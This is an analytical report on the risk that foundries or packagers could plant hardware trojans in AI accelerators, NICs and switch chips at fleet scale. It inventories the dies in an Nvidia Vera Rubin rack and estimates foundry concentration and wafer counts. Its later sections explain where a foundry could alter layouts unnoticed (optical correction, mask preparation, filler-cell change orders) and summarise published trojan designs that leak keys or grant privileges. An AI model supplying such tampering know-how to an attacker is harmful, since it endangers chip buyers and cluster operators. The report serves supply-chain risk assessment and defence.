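# Could AI accelerator and network chips be compromised at scale at a few foundries?

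## How AI chips are made and what factory tampering is

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind. Companies that train frontier AI models connect tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators into a cluster using network interface chips (NICs), which join each server to the network, and switch ASICs, custom chips that forward traffic between servers. Nvidia, AMD and most other companies that design these parts are fabless designers, meaning they own no chip factories. They pay a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung's contract business in South Korea, to manufacture their designs. Broadcom, which designs switch ASICs and accelerators, owns some plants for radio filters and laser parts, but it relies on outside foundries for its switch and accelerator chips, so this report counts it as a fabless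 designer.

Chip design and manufacturing are split between companies because of cost. TalTech, the Tallinn University of Technology, describes owning a foundry as a multibillion-dollar endeavour. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, reports that most design companies now rely on offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced manufacturing processes. A designer therefore has to trust that the finished chips contain the circuits it specified and nothing else. Factory tampering means that someone at the plant, or with power over it, has changed the chip.

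### From design to server

Engineers start designing an accelerator by writing code that describes the behaviour of its circuits in a hardware description language. They add ready-made blocks licensed from other companies ("third-party IP"). Software tools turn the code into a list of logic gates and connections, then place and wire those gates on the chip's surface. The gates are standard cells, small pre-drawn circuits that usually come from the foundry's own library. Up to this point, only the designer has the whole design, though the licensors know their own blocks.

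The result is a layout file, a geometric description of every layer of the chip in a format called GDSII or OASIS. When the designer sends it off, the foundry gets a complete drawing of the chip, but not the code or notes that explain what each region is for. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, say the designer must then trust that the file arrives safely, that nobody tampers with the masks or wafers during handling and transport, and that the process follows the specification exactly.

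Next the foundry adjusts the shapes so that they will print correctly at nanometre scale. A mask shop, often the foundry's own, then turns them into a mask set, the patterned plates that print the design on every wafer. A change to the mask data therefore ends up in every chip made from those masks, which makes a *fleet-wide implant* possible. For example, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with two large compute dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer), would need 200,000 dies. About 60 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so the cluster would need about 3,300 wafers even if every die works. A foundry may make duplicate plates for a run that size, but they all come from the same data.

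Wafers spend months in the plant, and then the foundry or a specialist test company tests each die. In this step, called wafer test, fine needles touch the die while a machine runs test patterns supplied by the designer, and dies that fail are rejected. The tester has the test program and electrical access to the chip's internal circuits, which is much less than having the layout but more than any later customer gets.

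The accelerator's memory comes from a second manufacturer. A memory company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies on top of a base die, and it normally keeps the stack's internal design to itself. The accelerator's designer buys the stacks as finished parts, so it has to trust the memory company too.

A packaging house, which may belong to the foundry, mounts the compute dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring between them. It needs drawings of that wiring and of the contact points, not of the transistors, but it is the last party to handle the bare dies before the package is closed. Final test then runs the complete part at full speed. At one of the two test stages, the manufacturer usually writes serial numbers, settings and sometimes secret keys permanently into the chip. The keys are used by the chip's *root of trust*, the small part that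 checks whether code loaded later is genuine.

Last, a server manufacturer solders the part to a board alongside power chips, NICs and the memory that stores firmware, the low-level software that runs each device. The manufacturer has the board drawings and often the firmware files, but not the accelerator's internal design.

*Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, from the European computing-research network HiPEAC, describes a chain that runs from the IP owner through the design house, foundry and assembly plant to the equipment maker and user. The design changes format along the way, so a designer can't compare the finished chip with the file sent out as one would compare two documents. Complete checking, from abstract specification to physical device, isn't available as a service today, and HiPEAC lists it among the things researchers should develop.

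### Trojans, and what people confuse them with

A hardware trojan is a deliberate malicious change to a chip's circuits. It has a *trigger*, the condition that activates it, and a *payload*, what it does once active. The trigger might be a rare pattern in the data or a counter reaching some value. For a trojan that runs all the time, the trigger is power. Puschner, Moos and colleagues give a kill switch and the leaking of information as example payloads, and note that an attacker can build a trojan by adding logic cells or replacing existing ones. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, a processor core, that replaces existing cells and gives a program privileges it should not have. The trigger matters because factory tests check that a chip does what it should, but cannot try every input that might activate something extra.

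Four kinds of tampering get mixed up in discussions of "compromised chips", and they call for different remedies.

Tampering in **design** happens before the layout file leaves the designer. It could come from an employee, a subverted design tool or a compromised block of licensed circuitry. A researcher quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* considers this much easier than tampering at the foundry, because design at this stage is so close to writing software. MITRE's *ASIC With Malicious Functionality*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, covers an attacker with access to a chip's development environment and rates the likelihood low and the severity high. These ratings are expert judgments, not measured rates. Changing foundries doesn't prevent this kind of tampering, because even an honest foundry will manufacture a trojan that is already in the layout file.

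Factory tampering means tampering at the foundry, mask shop, memory maker, test floor or packaging house. The term can reasonably include altering the layout file on its way there, since the result is the same. The attacker need not be the company. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the original design is free of tampering and that the attacker could be someone who intercepts the file, an intruder in the foundry's file storage or submission portal, or one employee with access to intermediate files. One person is enough for the attack they study, which swaps one standard cell for another from the same library while the rest of the plant works as normal. A fully malicious foundry could do far more, including changing the chemistry of individual transistors. Dorschel and colleagues study a limited attacker because, they concede, no practical defence exists against an unlimited one.

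Tampering in **delivery** happens after the chip is finished, when someone swaps it for a counterfeit or adds a component while the board is being assembled or stored in a warehouse. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors for military-grade chips under part numbers that did not exist. It received 40 offers from vendors in China, and several of them shipped parts. This was fraud rather than espionage, but it shows how easily a buyer in that market could be sold a fake chip.

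Tampering with **firmware** changes the code that runs on the chip, not the silicon itself. It can happen at any point in the supply chain, including on the factory's test floor, and again after the server is in use. An owner can replace bad firmware if the component that checks new code has not been compromised. A trojan in the silicon can't be patched, so the owner has to replace the chip or use a system that tolerates the trojan.

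### What the public record holds

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a commercial foundry, or anyone inside one, putting a hardware trojan into a customer's chip. The record consists of demonstrations, a few disputed or unexplained finds, and warnings.

Researchers at TalTech took the role of a rogue engineer at a chip factory and had a chip manufactured with trojans that leak data by varying its power consumption. According to SoS-VO's *The Threat of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than We Have Thought*, altering the layout to insert four trojans took a little over an hour with everyday design software. The team had already worked out its method and was attacking its own chip. The result is good evidence that the editing is quick, but little evidence of how long an outsider would need to understand an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors well enough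 to know what to edit.

The closest anyone has come to finding factory tampering in a chip in real use is a backdoor that researchers reported in the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable chip with many military uses. Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* didn't settle how the backdoor got there, but mentioned a nation-state as one possibility. It could also be a debugging feature that the designer never removed, and nobody has shown that a foundry was involved. Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 story about spy chips on server motherboards concerned board assembly, not chipmaking, and remains unconfirmed.

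SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, uses stronger language, calling trojans "tangible, not theoretical". The demonstrations support that claim if it means trojans are feasible, but public evidence doesn't show that foundries have inserted them.

The absence of publicly known cases is some evidence that chips have not been tampered with, but weaker evidence than one might hope. According to Puschner and colleagues, the US defence department first discussed hardware trojans publicly in 2005, so people have had two decades to look for them. But the imaging that would reveal a small trojan usually destroys the chip and takes expensive equipment and long hours of expert work. Few buyers do it, and a government that found a trojan might well keep it secret.

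### A scale for comparing attacks

Since there are no cases to count, analysts need another way to rank threats. The most developed method comes from the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a federation of US defence organisations that includes the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) describes how the method uses an attack's cost and utility as a proxy for its likelihood. Cost depends on the access, technology and investment the attack needs. Utility depends on the value of the attack's effect and on *targetability*, which is how far the attacker can choose which device is affected, when, and with what result. Each of these five criteria has three grades.

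| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One available point | One difficult point, or several available ones | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Existing public tools and research | Not publicly available, but little risk of failure | Feasible for a known adversary to develop |
| Investment | Up to about six person-years of specialist work | Up to 50 work-years across many skills | A nation-scale priority |
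| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | Attacker controls target and timing | Controllable, but only in a subset the attacker can't choose | Blind |

Level 1 threats are the most likely because they are cheap and useful to the attacker, so even modestly important systems should guard against them. Level 3 adds expensive or clumsy attacks, which only the most critical systems need to guard against. An attack that exceeds the level 1 limit on any criterion goes in a higher level.

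NSA's definitions of access can put the same foundry in the easiest or the hardest grade for an attacker, depending on whether the attacker commands the company or has to recruit its staff one by one. NSA counts "a foreign-owned company servicing part of the supply chain" as a single available point, which is the easiest grade. TSMC and Samsung therefore fall into that grade for any American designer, whatever their security is like. Several people performing different functions in the fabrication process count as several difficult points, which is the hardest grade.

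A shutdown counts as controllable under targetability only if the attacker can still choose its timing once the chip is in service. Making chips wear out early or fail on a preset date doesn't qualify. The NSA classes both as blind attacks, which it associates with a significant likelihood of discovery.

Another rule is that no networked component should get a lower level of protection than any component with which it has a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. In an AI cluster, the NICs and switches would then need the same level of protection as the accelerators. NSA gives the example of an even simpler part, a power-management chip, whose subversion could be catastrophic.

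The scale produces ranks, not probabilities, and JFAC built it to help US defence programmes decide what to guard against. It also covers deterrence only in part. It counts the access an attacker risks losing as part of the cost, but has no separate entry for the damage exposure would do to a foundry whose whole business is making chips from other companies' secret designs. For a commercial foundry, that damage could be the largest cost.

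### The August 2026 guidance

On 25 August 2026 the agency extended this work to custom chips with two reports, a threat catalogue for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) and a set of best practices for assurance level 1, both listed in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. The catalogue sorts possible compromises into 18 categories, including design requirements, IT systems, design software and third-party IP, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The best-practice report is the first of three, one for each level of assurance. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) confirms that the series will rate threats by the same five factors as the 2022 scale.

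According to a fuller account by Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, the level 1 report covers nearly every step described above, from design requirements to wafer manufacturing, testing, programming keys and settings, packaging and delivery. US defence programmes must still use accredited "trusted" suppliers unless they ask for a waiver, and the new guidance is for the stages that those suppliers don't cover. For the most advanced chips, that probably means most stages.

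However, the guidance fits AI hardware poorly. It mainly addresses packages that contain a single die. Rambus reports that multi-chip modules and 3D packaging are outside the guidance's primary scope, although parts of it may still apply, and that firmware is excluded entirely. An AI accelerator is a multi-chip package with stacked memory, and it runs a great deal of firmware. The report also treats confidentiality as mostly separate from assurance, so it is unclear whether the guidance covers a circuit that leaks a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would want).

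NSA's guidance for reconfigurable chips covered all three levels by June 2023, but for custom chips NSA lists only level 1. That level is for systems whose failure would leave essential capabilities intact, and a frontier cluster would not obviously belong there. The guidance is for defence programmes, so it does not bind commercial buyers. Participants at a NIST workshop in January 2026 included guidance for AI hardware and for chiplets, which are separate dies combined in one package, among their priorities.

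## Listing the plants behind each chip in a cluster

Nvidia manufactured none of the chips in an Nvidia rack, though its name is on most of the important ones. To find out who made them, a buyer can start with the parts list for one rack and list the separate dies inside each package. For each die, the buyer records the designer, the foundry and process, and the packaging house. The buyer can then group the entries by plant and multiply the counts by the number of racks.

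The list has to include minor parts, such as the chip that manages a server. Under the NSA's rule about trusted connections, that chip needs as much protection as the accelerator it manages. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides an AI data centre into four functional zones, including computing, data storage and access. Going through the zones one at a time is a good way to find parts that a list of GPUs would miss. The draft leaves the supply chain to a separate effort, so it doesn't help identify the plants.

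### One Nvidia rack

Nvidia's newest rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia says it is "now in full production", but *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported in July that it was still in early bring-up. Many clusters running today probably contain the previous generation, Blackwell.

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the rack. It lists 72 accelerator packages, each with two large 3nm compute dies, some smaller input/output dies and eight stacks of HBM4, the current generation of HBM. The rack also has 36 Vera CPUs and 36 NVLink 6 switch chips, which connect the accelerators inside the rack. Each compute tray has eight ConnectX-9 NICs. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* gives 18 trays per rack for this family, so the rack has 144 NICs.

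Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* adds 18 BlueField-4 chips to the list, which handle traffic between a server and the outside world. Every BlueField-4 module also carries an AST2600, a baseboard management controller designed by the Taiwanese company Aspeed. Operators use this small computer to control a server remotely.

In the table, "probably" marks an inference from earlier chips of the same kind. "To confirm" means that the entry still needs a source, not that the company is keeping the information secret.

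| Part | Number per rack | Designer | Foundry and process | Packaging house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin accelerator | 72 (144 compute dies) | Nvidia | TSMC, 3nm | Probably TSMC |
| Vera CPU | 36 | Nvidia | Probably TSMC, 3nm | To confirm |
| HBM4 memory dies | 576 stacks | Samsung, SK Hynix | Each company's own memory plants | Samsung in South Chungcheong; SK Hynix to confirm |
| HBM4 base die | 576 | Samsung, SK Hynix | Samsung's own 4nm; SK Hynix's probably TSMC | Part of the stack |
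| ConnectX-9 NIC | 144 | Nvidia | Probably TSMC; process to confirm | To confirm |
| NVLink 6 switch | 36 | Nvidia | Probably TSMC; process to confirm | To confirm |
| BlueField-4 | 18 in the reference design | Nvidia | Probably TSMC; process to confirm | To confirm |
| AST2600 management controller | 18 or more | Aspeed | To confirm | To confirm |
| Spectrum-6 network switch | None (sits outside the rack) | Nvidia | Probably TSMC; process to confirm | To confirm |
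| Optical engine | None (sits in the network switch) | Nvidia | TSMC silicon photonics | SPIL |

Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* names TSMC's 3nm process for the Rubin GPU, but the evidence for the switches comes from older parts. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Scales its Spectrum-X Ethernet Networking Platform* says the previous NVLink switch used TSMC's 4NP process. Wheeler's *Nvidia Reveals 51Tbps Ethernet Switch* reports that Spectrum-4, two generations back, used the same TSMC 4nm process as Nvidia's GPU at the time. Nvidia could have moved production of either switch chip since then, so someone signing a contract for a cluster should ask the company rather than rely on precedent.

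SK Hynix announced in 2024 that it planned to use TSMC's logic process for the HBM4 base die, so listing TSMC as the die's maker is an inference from that plan. If the inference is right, a part that a buyer would naturally list under South Korea contains a die made by TSMC. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, reports that Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on its own 4nm line.

The best-documented row in the table is the optical engine, which converts a switch's electrical signals to light. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production with 4x Fewer Lasers*, Nvidia named a company for each stage of production. TSMC fabricates the photonic silicon, and SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, packages and tests it. Lumentum makes the laser chips, TFC Communication builds them into modules, and Foxconn assembles the switch. The same breakdown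 from Nvidia for the accelerator would resolve most of the table's uncertain entries.

That row applies only to switches with the optics built into the package. Chu and colleagues expect the version with ordinary plug-in optical modules to be more common. Those modules usually contain signal-processing chips, often from other designers, so a cluster that uses them needs extra rows. The rack also has 288 memory modules for its CPUs, plus solid-state drives and a large number of power converters.

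Chu and colleagues describe BlueField-4 as Nvidia's older Grace CPU die packaged with a ConnectX-9 die. In Nvidia's reference design, BlueField-4 configures and monitors the eight ConnectX-9 NICs in its tray, so it contains the same network die as the parts it supervises, which a list of product names would hide. If both come from the same mask set, an alteration to that set would be in both. Most large cloud companies are expected to replace BlueField-4 with their own module or with a plain ConnectX-9, and the plain ConnectX-9 would still contain the shared die.

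### Whether another designer means another factory

A buyer who switches from Nvidia's GPUs to custom accelerators ("XPUs"), like those Google and Amazon commission, probably still relies on the same TSMC production lines. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports a finding by the market analysts TrendForce that AI GPUs and XPUs together kept TSMC's 5/4nm and 3nm lines full in the second quarter of 2026.

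Google designs its TPU accelerators with partners including Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures them, according to industry reporting. TSMC also reportedly makes Amazon's Trainium3, which Amazon describes as a 3nm chip. AMD has said that the compute dies of its MI450 series use TSMC's 2nm process. TSMC's main 3nm plant is in Tainan and its first 2nm plants are in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, so AMD's chip is probably the only one of the three that comes from a different plant, though the company and the government are the same.

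Network switches follow the same pattern. An owner who distrusts Spectrum-6 can buy Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 instead, but that chip probably comes from TSMC. Broadcom says it uses a 3nm process, which The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* takes to mean TSMC's N3. The inference is reasonable because few companies can make a chip like this.

One exception is Groq's first inference chip, which GlobalFoundries made on a 14nm process, according to SemiAnalysis. Competitors at the time mostly used TSMC's 7nm process. Groq, whose designs Nvidia now sells alongside Vera Rubin, could use an older process partly because its design keeps data in memory on the chip. Frontier training chips mostly use the newest process and stacks of HBM, which narrows the choice of plants.

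The small chips may come from more places, including China, which would concern an American buyer. TrendForce attributes part of the second-quarter growth of SMIC, China's largest foundry, to chips that surround the AI processor and to server networking orders. TrendForce doesn't say whose servers these are, and many could be Chinese. But power and management chips don't need 3nm transistors, so an owner can't assume they come from Taiwan just because the accelerator does.

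### Market shares in 2026

TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9% and SMIC 5.4% from the same research. These shares cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones made with decades-old processes, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production.

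The 72.5% figure can be roughly corrected for leading-edge chips. TSMC's revenue for the quarter was about $40.2 billion, and Samsung's foundry revenue was $3.26 billion. TSMC has reported that 5nm and newer processes have made up more than half of its wafer revenue since late 2024. Even if only half of TSMC's total revenue was leading-edge and all of Samsung's was, an assumption very generous to Samsung, TSMC would still have 86% of the two companies' combined leading-edge sales. This estimate ignores Intel and other small contract suppliers, and it measures revenue, not wafers. "Nearly always TSMC" is a more accurate guide than "72.5%" to where a frontier accelerator comes from.

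Advanced packaging is harder to put a number on. TSMC joins compute dies to HBM with a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which has two steps. First the dies go onto a finely wired base, and then that assembly goes onto the larger substrate that connects to the board. TSMC has long passed some of the second step to subcontractors such as SPIL, its parent company ASE, and Amkor. Analysts usually publish CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, which doesn't show which company handled a given accelerator. A buyer would need to ask Nvidia or AMD where each step took place for each part number. The subcontractors' percentage for 2026 also still needs to be confirmed. Packaging is clearly scarce, and Electronics360's *CPO switch production ramps up by Nvidia and Broadcom* (2026) lists it among the shortages that could hold back production of optical switches.

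HBM is the only one of these markets with real competition, and the ranking of its suppliers is changing. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by 박 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung's share had been 21% one quarter earlier. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based its estimate on regional export statistics before the companies reported results, so the second-quarter shares are more reliable.

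The export data are also useful for an inventory. Bernstein could separate Samsung's exports from SK Hynix's because Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province, while SK Hynix produces its HBM in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. In September, 22% of South Korea's HBM exports went to Malaysia, and Bernstein thinks SK Hynix accounted for much of that. Some stacks therefore pass through Malaysia, which a list of Taiwanese and Korean plants would leave out.

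A supplier's share of the whole market can also differ from its share of the memory in a particular accelerator. Micron has 18% of the market, but Chu and colleagues judged in February that it was "effectively out of the picture" for Rubin's HBM4. If that still holds, a Rubin cluster has two memory suppliers instead of three.

### How many chips one alteration reaches

The cluster of 100,000 accelerators described earlier, which serves as the example cluster from here on, needs 200,000 compute dies. Suppose each die measures 814 square millimetres, the size of the die in Nvidia's older H100. The number of whole dies on a round wafer is roughly

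πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second takes off the dies that the round edge cuts through. For a 300-millimetre wafer this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

Some dies on each wafer will be defective. At an assumed yield of 70%, each wafer gives about 44 usable dies, and the cluster needs about 4,500 wafers. Foundries keep their yields confidential, but the cluster would need about 6,300 wafers at a 50% yield and about 3,500 at 90%. A usable die can have some defects. Nvidia prints 91 cores on each Vera CPU and sells it with 88, so a die with a few bad cores can still go into a server.

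A production line that starts an illustrative 20,000 wafers a month could start all the wafers for the cluster in about a week. Although the cluster is enormous by data-centre standards, it is a fairly ordinary order for a leading foundry.

The same arithmetic works for the rest of the cluster, with chips in the same proportions as in the Vera Rubin rack. The number of network switches is based on an assumed two layers of Spectrum-6 chips, with enough capacity for every NIC to send at full speed. All die areas are assumptions, and the yield stays at 70%.

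| Die | Number in the example cluster | Assumed area | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator compute die | 200,000 | 814 mm² | 4,500 |
| HBM base die | 800,000 | 150 mm² | 2,700 |
| CPU compute die | 50,000 | 814 mm² | 1,100 |
| NIC, including those inside BlueField-4 | 225,000 | 200 mm² | 1,050 |
| Network switch main die | 4,700 | 814 mm² | 110 |

About 110 wafers would supply the main die of every network switch in the cluster (last row), and nearly all traffic between racks would pass through those switches. Plants normally move wafers in lots of up to 25. One full lot of switch dies would yield about 1,100 chips, enough for almost a quarter of the cluster's switches, while one lot of accelerator dies would supply about half a percent of the accelerators' silicon.

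How far an alteration spreads depends on where in the plant it enters. A change to the mask data spreads furthest, because it puts an implant in every copy of the chip, across the fleet and among other customers who buy the part. Making the chip at a second plant, including a new one outside Taiwan and South Korea, doesn't help if both plants print from the same altered data.

Changing one physical plate affects fewer chips, because a busy plant may have duplicates on other machines. The effect also depends on die size. A standard lithography machine prints a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, per exposure. Only one 814-square-millimetre die fits in that field, so an altered plate would change every die it prints. Four 200-square-millimetre NICs might fit, and altering one of the four copies would affect a quarter of the NICs from that plate, probably scattered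 across many customers.

Later tampering on one production line, packaging line or test floor reaches only the parts that pass through it. An alteration may also last only until the chip is revised. Designers revise their chips to fix faults or improve yield, and a revision needs new plates for at least some layers. If the designer replaces the altered layer, the alteration could disappear without anyone having noticed it. Otherwise, it could carry over into the new version.

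Samsung and SK Hynix each use their own HBM designs and masks, so an altered Samsung base die would end up only in Samsung stacks. If the two companies split the example cluster's order equally, and each accelerator carried stacks from just one of them, the alteration would still reach 50,000 accelerators, half the cluster.

Chip designers that use the same foundry are not independent suppliers, though they are usually counted that way. A buyer might split an order between Nvidia and AMD accelerators and connect them with Broadcom switches. The purchasing department would list three suppliers, but if the chips come from where the evidence above suggests, one foundry, TSMC, makes them all, in perhaps two plants and from at least three separate mask sets. Splitting the order still limits the harm from someone who can alter only one design. For example, a single engineer with access to Nvidia's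 mask data couldn't alter the AMD accelerators or the Broadcom switches. It doesn't limit the harm from someone who can give orders to TSMC.

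## Finding out what a foundry or packager can see and change

Someone who can give orders to TSMC still needs to know what to alter. TSMC's main source of information about a customer's chip is the layout file, which shows every transistor and wire. The designer normally can't leave any of the circuit out of the file, because the foundry makes only what the file shows.

### What the layout file leaves out

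The file comes without the engineers' code or notes. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a blockchain research company, traces a design through three forms: the source code, the netlist (a list of gates and their connections) and the layout. Each form has less information about what the parts are for than the one before. A signal named "debug_unlock" in the source code becomes one strip of metal among billions in the layout. Layout files still contain the names of standard pieces, such as a particular type of gate, and may also keep the names of larger blocks if the designer doesn't remove them.

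The layout also lacks most firmware and keys, because they are added to the chip later. The start-up code that many chips keep in permanent read-only memory is an exception, because each bit of it is a shape in the layout.

Keeping keys off a chip until after manufacture does not fully protect them. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) gives the full account of the TalTech experiment mentioned earlier. The chips in that experiment received encryption keys over a serial link after manufacture, but the trojans still leaked the keys by tapping the register that holds whatever key arrives.

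Few outsiders could check a layout for tampering. According to Flashbots, foundries' confidentiality agreements prohibit a fabless designer from publishing a layout made with a closed design kit, even if the designer licensed nothing else.

### Working back from shapes to functions

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) point out in *A2* that design companies routinely turn layouts into netlists when checking a chip before manufacture, so the software exists. Perez and Pagliarini needed 17 minutes to do this for their small chip.

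People who start with a finished chip have a much harder time than a foundry does. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Before reverse engineers can extract a netlist, they have to prepare the sample, photograph each layer, join the images and recognise the wires and transistors, with equipment that can cost millions of dollars. *Reversing the Clock* (2026) describes repeatedly repairing false short circuits and missing gates until the netlist stops changing. A foundry avoids the cost and the errors because it has the original drawing.

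Understanding the netlist is the hard part. *Highway to HAL* (2019), which introduced a software tool for this work, explains that the lack of labels, module boundaries and hierarchy makes a netlist much harder to read. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) surveys ways to recover some of that structure. Software can look for gates that together handle the bits of one number, find the edges of modules, or pick out the control units that step a circuit through its states. It can also test whether an unknown block does the same job as a known one, though it must first match their inputs.

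These methods are less proven than the number of papers suggests. Karadağ and colleagues found that netlist research often makes overly idealised assumptions and that academic work is falling further behind modern manufacturing processes. The key results could be reproduced with only seven of the 30 published sets of tools or data. But this is a weakness of the public research, and a foundry has several advantages that academics usually lack.

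The foundry has an advantage because it usually supplied the gates and knows what each one does. It often supplied the memory blocks too, so it knows which of their connections carry addresses and which carry data. An analyst can follow the wires outward from those connections.

Repetition also makes a chip's layout easier to interpret. Perez and Pagliarini say that AES, a standard encryption circuit, is easy to spot because it repeats the same structure for each round of encryption. The full design of Nvidia's H100 die has 144 copies of its main processing core, so an analyst who understands one copy understands most of the computing logic. Repetition doesn't reveal the security processor, which is the part an attacker seeking keys would want. However, some designers use an open design for their root of trust, such as Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together.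 An attacker can then compare the netlist with a public, labelled version.

Test structures give further clues. Nearly all large digital chips can link their registers into long chains so that a tester can load and read them. The chains show where the registers are, and an analyst can check a simulation of the netlist against the correct answers in the test program. *Reversing the Clock* adds that the structure and delays of the network that distributes the chip's timing signal hint at what the designers intended.

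An attacker needs to understand only part of the chip. Perez and Pagliarini assume only that the attacker can recognise one encryption core in a larger design. Yang and colleagues needed to find the bit in a processor that controls a program's privileges. They found it in a netlist with no meaningful names by simulating test programs that made the bit change at known moments.

Designers could try to hide more of a chip's design through logic locking or split manufacturing. Logic locking adds gates that work properly only after someone loads a secret key. *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022) warns that without locking or some other disguise, an attacker has full access to the original design. Split manufacturing hides some of the wiring by having a second, trusted plant add it. Perez and Pagliarini think this would leave an attacker with very little information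 to work from. Yang and colleagues are more doubtful, and cite research that recovered up to 96% of the missing wires from patterns in how layout software arranges a chip. This disagreement matters little for AI chips at present, because Perez and Pagliarini consider neither technique ready for large-scale production, and a 3nm designer would have trouble finding a second plant able to finish the wafers.

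### Where the foundry changes the data anyway

A foundry must alter a layout before printing it, and it has legitimate reasons to do so at several points. The designer becomes less able to check those changes as the process goes on.

| Step | Legitimate change | What the designer can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the file | The foundry may insert full drawings of its own cells and memories where the designer had only outlines | A checksum on arrival; a comparison if the foundry returns the merged file | Changes inside blocks for which the designer has no drawing |
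| Fill shapes | Software adds unconnected shapes so that each layer has an even density | The designer can add the fill itself, or compare the files and repeat the timing analysis | Changes after the comparison |
| Late fixes | The designer sends new versions of some layers | A shape-by-shape comparison of old and new files | Anything that isn't in the designer's copies |
| Optical correction | Software moves edges, adds helper shapes and may split a layer between masks | A view of the corrected data, often on the foundry's own system | Small changes among billions of altered edges |
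| Mask preparation | The mask shop converts the data into instructions for its writing machine | Inspection reports for the finished plates | Changes made to the data before inspection |

Optical correction makes the biggest difference. Light blurs and rounds shapes this small, so software distorts them in advance to make them print correctly. The corrected data look so different from the layout that a designer can't compare the two files directly. Checking the data would require simulating what the masks will print and comparing that with the layout. Foundries do this as quality control, but an outsider would need the foundry's process model, which is one of its most closely guarded secrets.

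Mask inspection can miss a change made to the data before the mask is written. Inspectors can compare a mask with the data used to write it, or compare two copies of the die on the same mask. An 814-square-millimetre die fills the whole field, so there is no second copy, and inspectors can only compare the mask with the altered data, which it will match.

The tools engineers use for late fixes also make tampering quick. Layout software can make such a fix, called an engineering change order, while leaving the rest of the chip almost untouched. The change can use spare gates, which designers often include for repairs, or replace filler cells, which fill the gaps between working gates in every digital layout. Perez and Pagliarini replaced filler cells using an ordinary change-order tool. In their scenario, the attacker makes the change while a foundry employee is preparing the file for production.

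### Trojans that researchers have put into layouts

After choosing a target, an attacker must find room for the trojan, reach the signals it needs, and wire its parts together. *T-TER* (2019) measures each of these problems separately.

Yang and colleagues showed how little space a trojan can need. They added a capacitor to the OR1200, an open-source processor, that gains charge each time a chosen wire switches. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the charge leaks away. A program written to switch it rapidly fills the capacitor, and the circuit then gives that program full privileges. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, while a version made from ordinary logic needed 91 gates.

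The attack worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five benchmark programs didn't set it off. But they had chosen and laid out the processor themselves, so they knew far more about it than a foundry would. They expect larger processors to offer more suitable wires, but didn't test this. They also point out that a large processor has several copies of each calculating unit, so a trigger attached to one copy may miss the program meant to activate it. This could be a serious problem for an attacker targeting an accelerator with more than a hundred cores.

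Perez and Pagliarini built a larger trojan with standard gates and commercial software. Their chip had four encryption cores, two using AES and two using a smaller cipher called Present. After each encryption, the trojan leaked the key two bits at a time by drawing slightly different amounts of power. Estimating the chip's speed and power took 48 minutes, and inserting all four trojans took six. With the netlist extraction, the total was an hour and 11 minutes. This excludes the time to find the targets, which they say depends too much on the attacker's skill to estimate. The power signal was well under a milliwatt, and nobody could pick that out from an accelerator drawing a kilowatt, so an attack on a cluster would need a different payload.

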